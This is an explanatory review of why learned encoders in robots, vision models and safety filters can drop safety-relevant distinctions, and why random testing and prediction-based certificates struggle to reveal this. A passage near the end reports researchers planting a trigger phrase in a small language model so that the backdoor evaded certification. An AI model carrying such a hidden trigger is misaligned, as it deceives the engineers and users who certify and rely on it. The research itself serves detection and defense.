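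The figure of 29 out of 30 depends partly on setting *α* to 4. With *α* = 1, only 3 of the 30 encoders trained to preserve safety information had a usable bound. The ordinary encoders had no usable bound at any value of *α* tested. All 59 encoders in the comparison kept the cart on the track, so the result concerns what engineers could show about an encoder, not how safely it behaved. The researchers excluded one ordinary encoder because its cart left the track in one run. The safety score was still 0.26 when that cart reached the end.

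The experiment is far from a certification procedure. The encoders received the four true state variables, whereas a real robot might have only camera images. Mootz and colleagues estimated the margins from sampled states, and a sample can miss the worst state on a fiber. They also did not build a safety filter from the results. Their theory assumes an encoder without memory, so it does not yet cover recurrent encoders.

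The exact detectability results apply to linear systems, but most robots and vehicles are nonlinear. *From detectability of abstract linear systems to exponential output-to-state stability and back* (2026) notes that the linear definition does not carry over straightforwardly to nonlinear systems. A linear test can also be too pessimistic. Toso and colleagues trained encoders on images of a simulated cart-pole and designed a controller from a linear approximation of the learned model. With encoders trained in the standard way, this controller failed in every trial. Two planners that used the same encoders but searched through sequences of actions succeeded in at least nine out of ten trials, so the representations still contained enough information to balance the pole.

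The impossibility proof requires a variable to be completely hidden, but a learned encoder may leave a faint trace of it, as the planner's encoder did with the block in the maze. In principle, a monitor could recover the variable from this trace. Nobody has yet worked out how long a record the monitor would need, or how much sensor noise it could tolerate, as the trace becomes fainter.

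## How a learned encoder drops what the sensor delivers, and how to test for it

The block in the maze appeared in every camera picture, but the planner's encoder kept almost no trace of it, even though nothing went wrong in training. An encoder keeps a detail only if doing so helps lower the training loss, the number that training minimizes. The loss can be low even when the encoder drops information that matters for safety.

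The loss for the planner's encoder had two parts. The first was the error in predicting the next representation from the current one and the action. An encoder could reduce this error to zero by turning every picture into the same numbers. The second was the error in working out the pushes on the ball from the representations before and after them, which forces the encoder to keep the ball's motion. The block stands still for the whole run and changes the ball's path only when the two touch, so encoding it probably does little to reduce either error. Mootz and colleagues note that an encoder can minimize a prediction loss while discarding every unstable part of the system.

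Encoders that learn from captions lose detail for a related reason. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures and captions on the web. Its training makes each picture's representation similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of the other captions in the same batch. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, calculate that if a picture's similarity to its own caption exceeds its similarity to a wrong one by a margin Δ, the wrong caption's weight in the update is at most e^(−Δ/*τ*), where *τ* is a setting called the temperature. With *τ* = 0.01, the value they use to retrain CLIP, this limit is about 0.14 for a margin of 0.02 and 0.00005 for a margin of 0.1. Once the encoder separates dogs from cars, those pairs hardly affect it. Only an almost correct caption, such as one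 for the same dog facing the other way, could make it record which way the dog faces, and few captions mention such details.

Adding a second loss that rewards detail does not easily solve this. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained CLIP's encoder with two losses at once in *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation*. One loss separated different classes of pictures, and the other rewarded representations from which a generative model could reconstruct the picture. The two losses pushed the representation in conflicting directions in 86.3 percent of training steps, and the first came to dominate. They had to design a single loss that serves both purposes.

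### Feature collapse and excessive invariance

Feature collapse occurs when a model gives a feature that was absent from its training data the same representation as a familiar one. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) explains that the model has not learned to map the two differently and may have had no incentive to do so. For example, a camera system trained only on open runways might give a closed runway, marked with a large X, the same representation as an open one.

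Excessive invariance is a broader problem, in which the representation stays the same when something important changes, whether or not that change occurred in the training data. Designers often want some invariance, and may train an encoder to give a picture and a recolored copy similar representations so that it recognizes a cat in any light. But the same training can make the encoder ignore whether a signal lamp is red or green.

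*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) considers the extreme case of an encoder that keeps which objects and colors occur in a scene, but not which color belongs to which object. Such an encoder gives a red cube beside a blue ball the same representation as a blue cube beside a red ball. The paper proves that the encoder cannot match both scenes to their correct captions, because any advantage for the correct caption in one scene is an equal disadvantage for the correct caption in the other.

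One proposed safeguard limits distances from both sides:

*c* · *d*(*y*, *y′*) ≤ ‖*E*(*y*) − *E*(*y′*)‖ ≤ *C* · *d*(*y*, *y′*)

Here *d* measures how different two observations are, and *c* and *C* are positive constants. The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit prevents a tiny change in the input from causing a large jump in the output. Valentin reviews three ways to approach this condition. Designers can penalize the network when its output responds too weakly to its input, but this can make training unstable. They can limit how much each layer stretches its input. They can also use a reversible network, which Valentin considers too restrictive and computationally demanding for locating an aircraft on a runway.

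The hard part is defining *d*, which has to measure differences in meaning. A passing cloud changes pixels across the whole image of a runway, while a distant person on the runway changes only a few dozen. A lower limit based on pixel differences would therefore do far more to preserve the cloud than the person.

### Pictures that CLIP represents almost identically

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched two large collections for pairs of pictures that look different but have nearly the same CLIP representation. The researchers used DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without captions, to judge which pictures look different. A pair qualified if its cosine similarity, which is 1 for representations that point in the same direction, was above 0.95 for CLIP and below 0.6 for DINOv2. The researchers then identified the visible differences and wrote 300 simple questions about 150 pairs, such as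 whether a dog faces left or right.

People answered 95.7 percent of the questions correctly. Multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures, got credit for a pair only when they answered both questions about it correctly. Of the models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini beat the 25 percent expected from guessing.

On a related test of matching pictures to captions, larger networks and more data helped with only two of nine kinds of difference. Ten CLIP-type encoders got between 19 and 39 percent of pairs right, and the largest, with five billion parameters, got 33 percent. These scores do not measure how often CLIP fails in ordinary use, because the researchers chose pairs that CLIP handles poorly.

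Nearly identical representations also do not prove that the encoder has lost the information. CLIP's encoder produces one summary vector for the whole picture and separate vectors for small patches of it, but CLIP uses only the summary vector to match images with text. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) compares CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, a language model that reads the patch vectors from the same unchanged encoder. On pairs that differ in whether one object is to the left or right of another, CLIP got 1.9 percent right and LLaVA-1.5 got 93.2 percent. A version of LLaVA-1.5 trained on the summary vector alone got 8.7 percent right, while a comparable version trained with the patch vectors got 68.9 percent.

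The fibers therefore depend on which of the encoder's numbers the later stages use, and engineers have to test exactly those numbers. The later stages can also lose information. *Blinded by Language* reports that multimodal models do 10 to 15 percent worse than their own vision encoders on tasks such as object recognition.

Newer encoders have improved, but unevenly. Wang and colleagues still describe CLIP as the standard image encoder for such models. Their retraining method, which uses DINOv2 as a guide, raised the score on the CLIP pairs to 24.2 percent. A rival method reached 19.0 percent, and both scores are below chance. Methods that retrain CLIP with a generative model, such as *un²CLIP* (2025), do better. *FineViT* (2026) describes additional losses that make SigLIP 2, a later alternative to CLIP, retain local features. Yet *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in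 CLIP* (2026) found that the similarities between pictures follow nearly the same pattern in SigLIP 2 as in its predecessor. Many pictures of the same class are still less similar to each other than to some pictures of another class.

The strongest current models still miss details that other models find. In *MarrBench* (2026), a test of classic vision tasks, Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.2 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each scored 60.2. On a picture of a faulty circuit board, Gemini and Qwen3.8 marked both a solder bridge and a defect in a thin trace, while Claude and GPT-6.1 marked only the bridge. One picture is not enough to rank the models, and the result does not show whether the trace defect was lost in the encoder or after it.

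### Three encoders in the maze

The maze experiment shows what a lost distinction costs a safety filter. Mootz and colleagues recorded 3,000 runs of random actions, each consisting of five pushes on the ball. An action counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. The researchers then built three filters that brake whenever they refuse an action:

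- The first filter puts a classifier on the planner's encoder, which learned without safety labels.
- For the second filter, they trained the same kind of encoder with an added loss for predicting the safety labels, so that the planner and the filter could share it.
- The third filter has a separate encoder, which learned only from the safety labels and reduces each observation to 20 numbers.

Each action gets a danger score, and the filter refuses it if the score reaches a threshold. To compare the filters fairly, the researchers set the threshold by conformal calibration, which keeps the average share of new hazards missed to at most a chosen rate *δ*. They sorted the scores of *n* hazards that were not used in training and took the *k*-th lowest as the threshold, where *k* is *δ*(*n* + 1) rounded down. With 598 hazards and a rate of 2 percent, 0.02 × 599 = 11.98, so the threshold was the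 11th lowest score.

The guarantee requires the old and new scores to be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. A new hazard is then equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the order. The filter misses it only if it is among the 11 lowest, which has a probability of 11 ÷ 599, or 1.8 percent. The scores are exchangeable if the hazards come independently from the same source and the engineers fixed the scoring rule before looking at any of the hazards.

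Conformal calibration works with any score, but a bad score leads to more refusals. A random score would meet the 2 percent limit by refusing about 98 percent of all actions, safe and hazardous alike. The method also needs at least 1/*δ* − 1 held-out hazards, where *δ* is the limit. That is 49 hazards for a limit of 2 percent and 999,999 for one in a million.

| | Planner's encoder | Encoder trained jointly with safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
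|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Scene pairs separated | 0 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |

All three filters met the 2 percent limit within sampling error. The filter on the planner's encoder met it even though it did not distinguish the two scenes in any of the 600 pairs. It refused both scenes in 484 pairs and accepted both in the other 116. But it accepted 15.3 percent of the hazards that the block caused.

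These figures are compatible because most hazards came from the walls. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 hazards involve the block. If the filter misses 15 of these and 3 of the other 900, its overall miss rate is 1.8 percent. If the same filter is then used where the block causes half of all hazards, its miss rate rises to almost 8 percent. Exchangeability no longer holds, and the original calibration would not reveal the change.

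Engineers could limit missed hazards caused by the block by calibrating on those hazards alone. They would first need a record of which hazards the block caused, and a filter whose representation lacks the block would have to refuse even more actions that are safe.

The separate encoder ranked first on overlap, the share of safe cases grouped in the same cell as at least one hazard, whether the representation was divided into 50, 100 or 200 cells. Refusals also depend on how easily a classifier can use the numbers it receives. The same small classifier refused 25.9 percent of safe actions when it received the true state, including the block's position. It refused fewer with the separate encoder, whose training had already arranged the information for this task.

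Mootz and colleagues then let the planner steer toward goals. Without a filter, it reached 72 percent of the reachable goals, but 48 percent of all runs ended in contact with a wall or the block. With the filter on the planner's encoder, it reached only 39 percent, mostly because the filter kept stopping it. With the filter on the separate encoder, it reached 72 percent again, and contacts fell to 7 percent of runs. Most of these contacts were with walls, which the other two filters avoided better. The calibration guarantee does not extend to these runs, because a planner chooses different actions from the random ones in the calibration data. The study also covers only one maze and one planning model.

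### Wax and rice on a real robot

The robot experiments by Kim and colleagues concern distinctions that the camera itself barely captures. With only a color camera, the filter usually failed to keep the wax from overheating. It tended to intervene early, but its learned fallback action left the pan on the hotplate.

A simulated version suggests how this can happen. A vehicle heats up inside a hot zone, but the color picture shows the damage only after the vehicle leaves. A filter trained on those pictures learned to keep the vehicle in the zone, where the damage never became visible.

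To diagnose such gaps, Kim and colleagues estimated the mutual information between the observation and the safety label. This is the amount by which the observation reduces uncertainty about the label:

normalized mutual information = [*H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)] ÷ *H*(*Y*)

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about whether the situation is safe, and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty that remains once the observation is known. The result is 0 if the observation gives no information about safety and 1 if it determines whether the situation is safe. The estimate comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the encoder's output while the encoder is left unchanged. It is a lower bound because a better classifier might extract more information.

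For the wax, the value was 0.221 with the color camera and 0.801 with infrared. Plain accuracy made the color camera look much better, at 87 percent compared with 97 percent for infrared, because a probe can score well on accuracy by always giving the more common answer. The wax estimates rest on little data, since the researchers had 40 recordings and used only a tenth of them for evaluation.

In the rice task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either full or empty. The color camera scored 0.962 because the label recorded whether rice had already spilled, and spilled rice is easy to see. But the camera-only model predicted a spill probability below 0.2 for more than half of the movements that then caused a spill. With a touch sensor on the robot's finger, the model made this mistake only once. A probe therefore has to predict the future outcome as well as the present one.

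Kim and colleagues tried a different remedy for each task. For the wax, they trained the model to reconstruct infrared pictures from color pictures, so that the robot needed only the color camera in operation. The robot then lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The normalized mutual information stayed low, at 0.15, because training cannot add information to a color picture, but the model got better at forecasting what lifting the pan would do. The robot still could not tell when to lift the pan, and acted earlier and at more variable temperatures than with infrared. This was good enough because lifting the pan too early does no harm.

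For the rice, they used conformal calibration with 50 recorded spills and a permitted miss rate of 12 percent. They then ran 100 trials for each set of sensors, 50 with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one.

| | Full bottle: robot pours | Empty bottle: robot refuses to pour |
|---|---|---|
| Color camera only | 14% | 82% |
| Color camera and touch sensor | 14% | 40% |

Both versions missed the same share of spills, close to the permitted rate. The camera-only version achieved this rate by blocking 82 percent of harmless movements. Its two error rates add up to 96 percent, close to the 100 percent of a rule that cannot tell full bottles from empty ones. The touch sensor helped the robot tell them apart, whereas calibration only made it cautious.

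### A test procedure

These experiments suggest a sequence of tests for engineers who already suspect that an encoder drops a particular distinction. The first step is to build matched pairs of scenes that differ only in that distinction and require different decisions. Mootz and colleagues simulated many positions and speeds of the ball with the block in two different places. They kept the 1,794 combinations in which the ball could still brake safely at the start and the same action was hazardous in exactly one of the two scenes. They then drew 600 of these at random.

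The engineers then compare the two observations in each pair. If the observations are identical, the sensor is the problem. If they differ, the engineers compare the two representations, and then the filter's two decisions. A pair should count as separated only if the filter refuses the hazard and accepts the safe action. Scoring each scene separately would give 50 percent to a filter that refuses everything.

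A large distance between the representations of two scenes does not ensure that a filter will separate them. The jointly trained encoder's filter separated only a tenth of the pairs, even though that encoder placed the two scenes of a typical pair about a thousand times farther apart, relative to other scenes, than the planner's encoder did.

The other tests add evidence that pairs alone cannot provide:

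| Test | What engineers need | Sign of a problem | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | A simulator or staged scenes | The filter gives both scenes the same answer | Differences that nobody staged |
| Probe for mutual information | Recordings with present and future safety labels | A value near 0, or much lower than with another sensor | Information that a linear probe cannot extract |
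| Overlap | A log of actions labeled safe or hazardous | A higher value than another encoder at the same resolution | Hazards that are not in the log |
| Fiber-defect estimate | The true state and a graded measure of safety | Very different safety at nearly the same representation | The worst states, if the sample lacks them |

The fiber defect is how far true safety can fall between states on one fiber. Mootz and colleagues estimated it in two ways in their cart-pole study and kept the larger estimate. The first is the largest drop in safety between recorded states with nearly equal representations, so it compares states on neighboring fibers rather than on a single fiber. The second comes from searching along a recorded state's fiber for less safe states. This search can miss parts of the fiber or include states that the system never reaches.

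Feature collapse needs a different test, because the feature must be new to the model. Valentin proposes removing the pictures with the highest and lowest tenth of values for one variable, such as an aircraft's offset from the runway's center line, and retraining the model on the rest. Engineers then find the range that contains 98 percent of the training pictures' representations. At most 2 percent of the removed pictures should have representations inside that range.

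After calibration, engineers should also report misses separately for each known cause of hazards. In the maze, this breakdown revealed a problem that was not visible in the overall miss rate.

### Choosing a remedy

When the observations in a matched pair are the same, as with the rice bottle, the designers need another sensor. That sensor adds cost and can fail, and it does not help if the encoder discards its signal.

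Richer supervision in training adds no hardware to the finished system, but its results have been mixed. A loss that preserved the cart's position worked well in the cart-pole study, and infrared pictures improved the robot's behavior around the wax. In the maze, however, adding safety labels to the planner's training changed little, possibly because the labels trained the encoder to separate hazards in general, most of which involve walls, while the cart-pole loss targeted one specific quantity. Training the encoder to keep more detail of every kind may not help either. Ma, Ge and colleagues (2025) found in *GenHancer* that representations that allow a perfect reconstruction of the picture are not always the most useful ones.

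A separate safety encoder gave the best result in the maze and doesn't require changing the planner. It has the strongest evidence so far of any remedy for cases where the picture contains the distinction but the planner's encoder drops it, although that evidence comes from a single simulated task. The safety encoder needs enough labeled hazards of each kind, and it can also drop a distinction that rarely affects those labels.

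All of these tests depend on someone first identifying the distinction. Testers build a pair with and without a block, or train a probe for temperature, only if they already suspect that the block or the temperature matters. The overlap test comes closest to an exception, because it needs only safe and hazardous labels, not a list of causes. But the researchers had put the block into the maze and decided that touching it counted as a hazard. A log without blocks would not have revealed this weakness in the planner's encoder.

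The search for CLIP pairs compared two encoders to find candidates without a list of differences. People still had to identify the differences and decide which mattered. Such a search also cannot find a distinction that both encoders drop.

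## What training data and test data cannot show

In random testing, engineers set aside part of their data, run the finished model on it and count the mistakes. If two features of the input always occur together in the data, neither training nor random testing can show which of them the model uses. Random testing therefore doesn't remove the need to identify distinctions in advance.

### Two features that always agree

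Suppose a camera on a train has to trigger the brakes when a person is on the track. The railway collects its pictures at work sites, where everyone wears an orange vest. Every picture with a person therefore also shows a vest, and every other picture shows neither. Four simple rules fit these pictures perfectly:

| On the track | In the data? | Brake for a person | Brake for a vest | Brake only for both | Brake for either |
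|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a vest | Yes | Brake | Brake | Brake | Brake |
| Nothing | Yes | Go | Go | Go | Go |
| Person without a vest | No | Brake | Go | Go | Brake |
| Discarded vest | No | Go | Brake | Go | Brake |

Test pictures from the same sites have the same gap, so all four rules score 100 percent, and adding more pictures from those sites would not help. Two of the rules would let the train hit a person in ordinary clothes, even though the camera would record that person clearly.

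The number of rules that fit the data grows quickly with the number of features that always agree. If *k* yes-or-no features always agree, the data contain only 2 of their 2ᵏ possible combinations, so 2^(2ᵏ − 2) yes-or-no rules fit. That is 4 rules for two features, 64 for three and about a billion for five.

Two more pictures would settle the matter here, but the railway would have to suspect that vests matter before it knew to add them. A picture of a person in ordinary clothes would rule out "vest" and "both", and a picture of a discarded vest would rule out "either". *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalizes this idea as the smallest stress test that distinguishes between two candidate models.

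### Models with equal scores and different behavior

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) relates this idea to the "Rashomon effect", which the statistician Leo Breiman described in 2001 and named after a film in which several coherent accounts of the same events coexist.

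D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. On ordinary test pictures, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. The pixelated pictures were harder for every copy, but that alone does not explain why accuracy varied more than twenty times as much between copies.

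The researchers found a similar pattern in a medical system that detects eye disease in pictures of the retina. They trained ten versions that again differed only in random starting values. The versions' accuracy varied more on pictures from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Only 287 pictures came from that camera type, but sampling noise alone would rarely produce such a large difference.

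### How shortcuts arise

A model learns a shortcut when it relies on a feature that helps only during training. Underspecification is one way this happens. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that many models can do well on data from the same source as the training data, even though only some of them have learned the intended solution.

A shortcut can also be the best available rule for the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. The marks may reflect information missing from the picture, such as the result of an examination, in which case the most accurate model for those pictures has to use them. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines spurious features in this narrower sense, as features that carry information about the answer that the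 proper features lack, but do so only in training. The ink fits this definition but the vest does not, because a vest adds no information once the model has detected the person.

When several rules fit the training data, training may still favor one. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study inputs that are long lists of entries, each +1 or −1. The correct answer depends on whether the first two entries differ. The third entry almost always gives the same answer, and this shortcut is simpler because the network does not have to combine two entries. They prove that a small network learns the shortcut first. As the lists get longer, the network's accuracy approaches 100 percent on inputs where the shortcut gives the correct answer and 0 percent on inputs where it does not. This happens even when the data would be enough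 to learn the correct rule if the shortcut were absent.

The proof covers two-layer networks and requires the share of exceptions to shrink toward zero as the lists grow. If that share stays constant, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the correct rule but also keeps the shortcut. For the railway, this suggests that a network may rely more on a patch of orange than on the shape of a human body, and that keeping the share of exceptions in the data constant could help. The National Academies identify the lack of practical methods to prevent or detect shortcuts as a research gap.

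### How many examples would certify a model

If a few extra pictures can separate four rules, a large enough set of examples might single out the intended rule among all the models that training could produce. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) calculate how large that set must be. They define a certificate as a set of labeled examples that only the intended function and its exact equivalents can match.

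They first consider circuits of threshold gates, which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold. Suppose such a circuit classifies black-and-white pictures of 8 by 8 pixels, and the engineers allow the learned model one more gate than the task needs. The proof then works as follows:

1. Choose 40 of the 64 pixels. Their possible patterns divide all pictures into 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, blocks.
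2. For each block, use the extra gate to recognize its pattern and force a fixed answer there. Choose the answer that is wrong for at least half of the block. The resulting "deceiver" agrees with the intended circuit everywhere else.
3. The blocks do not overlap, so one example can expose at most one deceiver. A certificate therefore needs at least 1.1 trillion examples.

In general, the number grows exponentially with the size of the input. A test set that grows only polynomially, for example as the square of the input size, eventually leaves almost all the deceivers undetected. The result holds for every function that the smaller circuit can compute, including some that a modest number of examples would certify without the extra gate. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove a similar result for a simplified type of transformer, the architecture behind large language models. One extra attention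 head, which combines information from different positions in the input, is enough for their result to hold if the model also gets six more numbers per position.

The theorems assume that the examiner sees only inputs and outputs, and that the model could be any function the larger architecture can compute. They also assume that the model must be exactly or almost exactly correct. If the examiner accepts errors on a fixed share of all possible inputs, a polynomial number of well-chosen examples is enough. But an error rate of one in a billion still allows 18 billion wrong answers on the 64-pixel pictures. This rate also gives every picture equal weight, although a real camera may capture some of them every day and never capture most of them.

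The proof does not show that ordinary training produces such deceivers. To test whether it does, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained transformers to recognize correct additions of binary numbers, 150 for each of three lengths, and kept those that passed large checks without error. With 10-bit numbers, ten of the models they kept still made mistakes on held-out sums, and no two failed on the same input. Ten well-chosen examples would have exposed them all, but random sampling would have needed about 3.01 million examples, or 96 percent of the test set, for a 95 percent chance of doing so.

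The paper leaves open several ways around these limits. A trusted verifier could supply counterexamples, so testers would not have to find rare mistakes by chance. Access to intermediate calculations could also reveal errors that are not visible in the final answers. Training may favor certain functions so strongly that most deceivers never arise. In the experiment, testing only four kinds of proposed sums per pair of numbers covered most of the known error locations, although one faulty 12-bit model had no errors among the sums tested.

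A verifier needs an independent source of correct answers. Addition has one, but detecting a person on a track does not, because nobody has a complete formal definition of what counts as a person on a track. Some control tasks have a table of correct answers for a limited grid of inputs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes a method that checks a network against such a table at every grid point and stores each deviation. Because every point is checked, there is no generalization gap to estimate on the grid.

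### Certificates that use only predictions

Engineers can calculate accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage from the test inputs, the correct labels and the model's predictions. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove that no certificate based only on these can distinguish certain reliable models from compromised ones.

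The proof uses an input *v* that is zero throughout the certification data. Two models are identical except that one ignores *v* and the other adds *W* · *v* to its score. While *v* is zero, the added term is also zero, so the models make the same predictions and get the same result on every measure based on those predictions. In a numerical check with *W* = 8, the two models' predictions were identical during certification. Once *v* became nonzero, the reliable model was 82 percent accurate and the compromised one 41 percent.

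The proof also applies when *v* marks a real danger, such as the large X on a closed runway. The unsafe model is then the one that ignores *v*. On a test set of only open runways, it gets the same results as a model that responds correctly to the X.

The theorem is an existence result, and Shakhovska and colleagues state that it does not mean deployed models typically contain such an input. It covers certificates calculated before deployment on a fixed distribution of test cases. It does not cover monitors that observe the inputs in operation, or methods that read the model's weights, gradients or internal activations. A second theorem covers inputs that are almost always close to zero. In that case the certificates differ slightly, and the difference shrinks as the input gets closer to always being zero.

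Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that detection requires access to the model's internals. That follows only if the certification data stay fixed. A tester can expose the difference from predictions alone by adding cases with *v* = 1, but must know about *v* to do so. Access to the internals has limits too. The researchers planted a trigger phrase in a small language model's training data. Coverage on clean data stayed at 88 to 90 percent, while the attack's success rate rose from 39 to 99 percent. Their analysis of the model's explanations used clean texts, so it could not reveal the trigger either.

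An explanation also applies only to the model it describes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that another training run could produce an equally accurate model with entirely different internal workings. Engineers who certify a frozen model can accept this limit, but they have to repeat the analysis after retraining.

### How much testing a rare failure requires

Even when random samples include dangerous cases, demonstrating a very low failure rate takes an enormous number of samples. If a component has probability *p* of failing in each independent trial, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After *n* trials without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*.

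Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons. After 100 operations without a certain complication, its risk could still be 3 percent. The same rule gives the testing time for the FAA's limits on failure conditions:

| Failure condition | Permitted rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Continuous flight by one aircraft |
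|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

A single failure during the test raises the last requirement from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion. If the engineers fix the fault, they have a new program and the count of hours starts again, unless they can show that the change did no harm. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli examined whether a trend of falling failure rates could shorten the test. They extrapolated data from six programs to a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Finding the last bug that had to be removed to reach that target would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

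Simulation can cover far more hours than real flight. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), but point out that doubt then shifts to the test equipment and to the "oracle" that decides whether each answer is correct. If a simulator gives every worker a vest, even three billion simulated hours will not reveal the railway's problem.

Rare conditions can also be missing from the sample. If a condition occurs in one case out of a million, there is about a 37 percent chance, (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, that a million independent random samples contain no example of it. Three million samples give a 95 percent chance of at least one example, but one is hardly enough to learn from or to measure a failure rate. Video makes this worse because neighboring frames are not independent. At 30 frames per second, a million frames cover just over nine hours,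 perhaps all on a single sunny day.

Engineers can reduce the testing time if they have other grounds for confidence. Conservative Bayesian inference, which *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reviews, combines failure-free operation with earlier evidence, such as experience with similar systems. Suppose assessors are 90 percent sure that a program has no faults and assume nothing about its failure rate if it has any. After *n* failure-free hours, the probability of a failure in the next *n* hours is at most 2.6 percent. The limit is 17 percent if they are only 50 percent sure, and there is no useful limit if they have no initial confidence that the program is free of faults.

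This helps a simple program more than a neural network. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) consider a perfect learned model unlikely for any real-world application because testers find failures too easily.

### What a representative sample supports

Random testing is still useful. If engineers draw *n* independent cases from the conditions of use and keep them out of training, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95 percent confidence that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most √(3 ÷ 2*n*), or 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 cases. This margin does not depend on the network's size or on which features it uses. If people without vests almost never appear on the track, a model that detects people by their vests really does have a low error rate there.

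Bounds calculated from the training data are much weaker, because they have to hold for every model that training could have selected. The simplest such bound replaces the 3 in the formula with 3 plus the logarithm of the number of possible models. A network with a million 32-bit weights has up to 2^32,000,000 possible settings, a number whose logarithm is about 22 million. With a million training examples, the margin is then about 330 percentage points, which makes the bound useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100 percent. More refined bounds exist, but according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, EASA concedes in its guidance that they are typically too loose for large networks, even though the guidance asks for quantified generalization bounds.

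Bensalem and colleagues define exactly what a sound test estimates:

generalization error = Σ over *x* of [1 if the model is wrong on *x*, otherwise 0] · *O*(*x*)

*O*(*x*) is the operational profile, the probability that the input *x* occurs in use. The result is the probability of failure on a random demand, a standard measure in functional safety. If the labels are correct and the sample follows the profile, a test supports a claim about this average for one frozen model, at a stated confidence level. It does not support a claim about any particular input, a rare condition, or a railway with a different profile. The National Academies warn that theory based on a single fixed distribution breaks down when the distribution changes, "as it inevitably does in real applications".

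For a known condition, engineers can support a much stronger claim by testing it separately. Suppose the railway stages 3,000 independent scenes with people in ordinary clothes and the component detects all of them. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 0.1 percent on its miss rate in such scenes. If no such person appears on the track in three million hours of records, the same rule gives an upper limit of about one occurrence in a million hours. Multiplying the two limits gives at most one miss in a billion hours, with at least 90 percent confidence, provided that the staged scenes resemble real ones. *CUBICS* (2026) similarly estimates a self-driving car's failure rate separately for each situation instead of estimating one overall rate.

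The calculation covers only this one condition, and the railway needs a similar argument for every other condition that could cause a miss. The list of those conditions should come from hazard analysis and the description of the operating domain. If nobody thought to stage a condition, the only evidence about it is the random sample, which may contain no examples of it.

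## Whether detectors of unfamiliar inputs can fill the gap

A component may not need training on a distinction if it can detect that an input is unlike its training data. The railway's camera system has never received a picture of a person without a vest. If it raised an alarm at the first such picture, the train could slow down even though nobody had considered people in ordinary clothes. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the goal as answering "I do not know" instead of answering incorrectly.

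An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data. In a covariate shift, the input looks different but the right answer stays the same, as when fog covers a runway. In a semantic shift, the input contains something new, and none of the model's possible answers is right. An OOD detector computes a familiarity score for each input and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold. Aviation regulators ask for this kind of monitoring. Many detectors reuse numbers the network already computes, so they need no extra sensor and no examples of unfamiliar inputs.

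### Two familiarity scores

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's representation *z* lies from the training examples. Engineers first calculate the average representation *μ*ₖ of each class *k*, and a matrix Σ that records how much the numbers in the representation vary and how they vary together. The score is

familiarity = − smallest value over *k* of (*z* − *μ*ₖ) Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ

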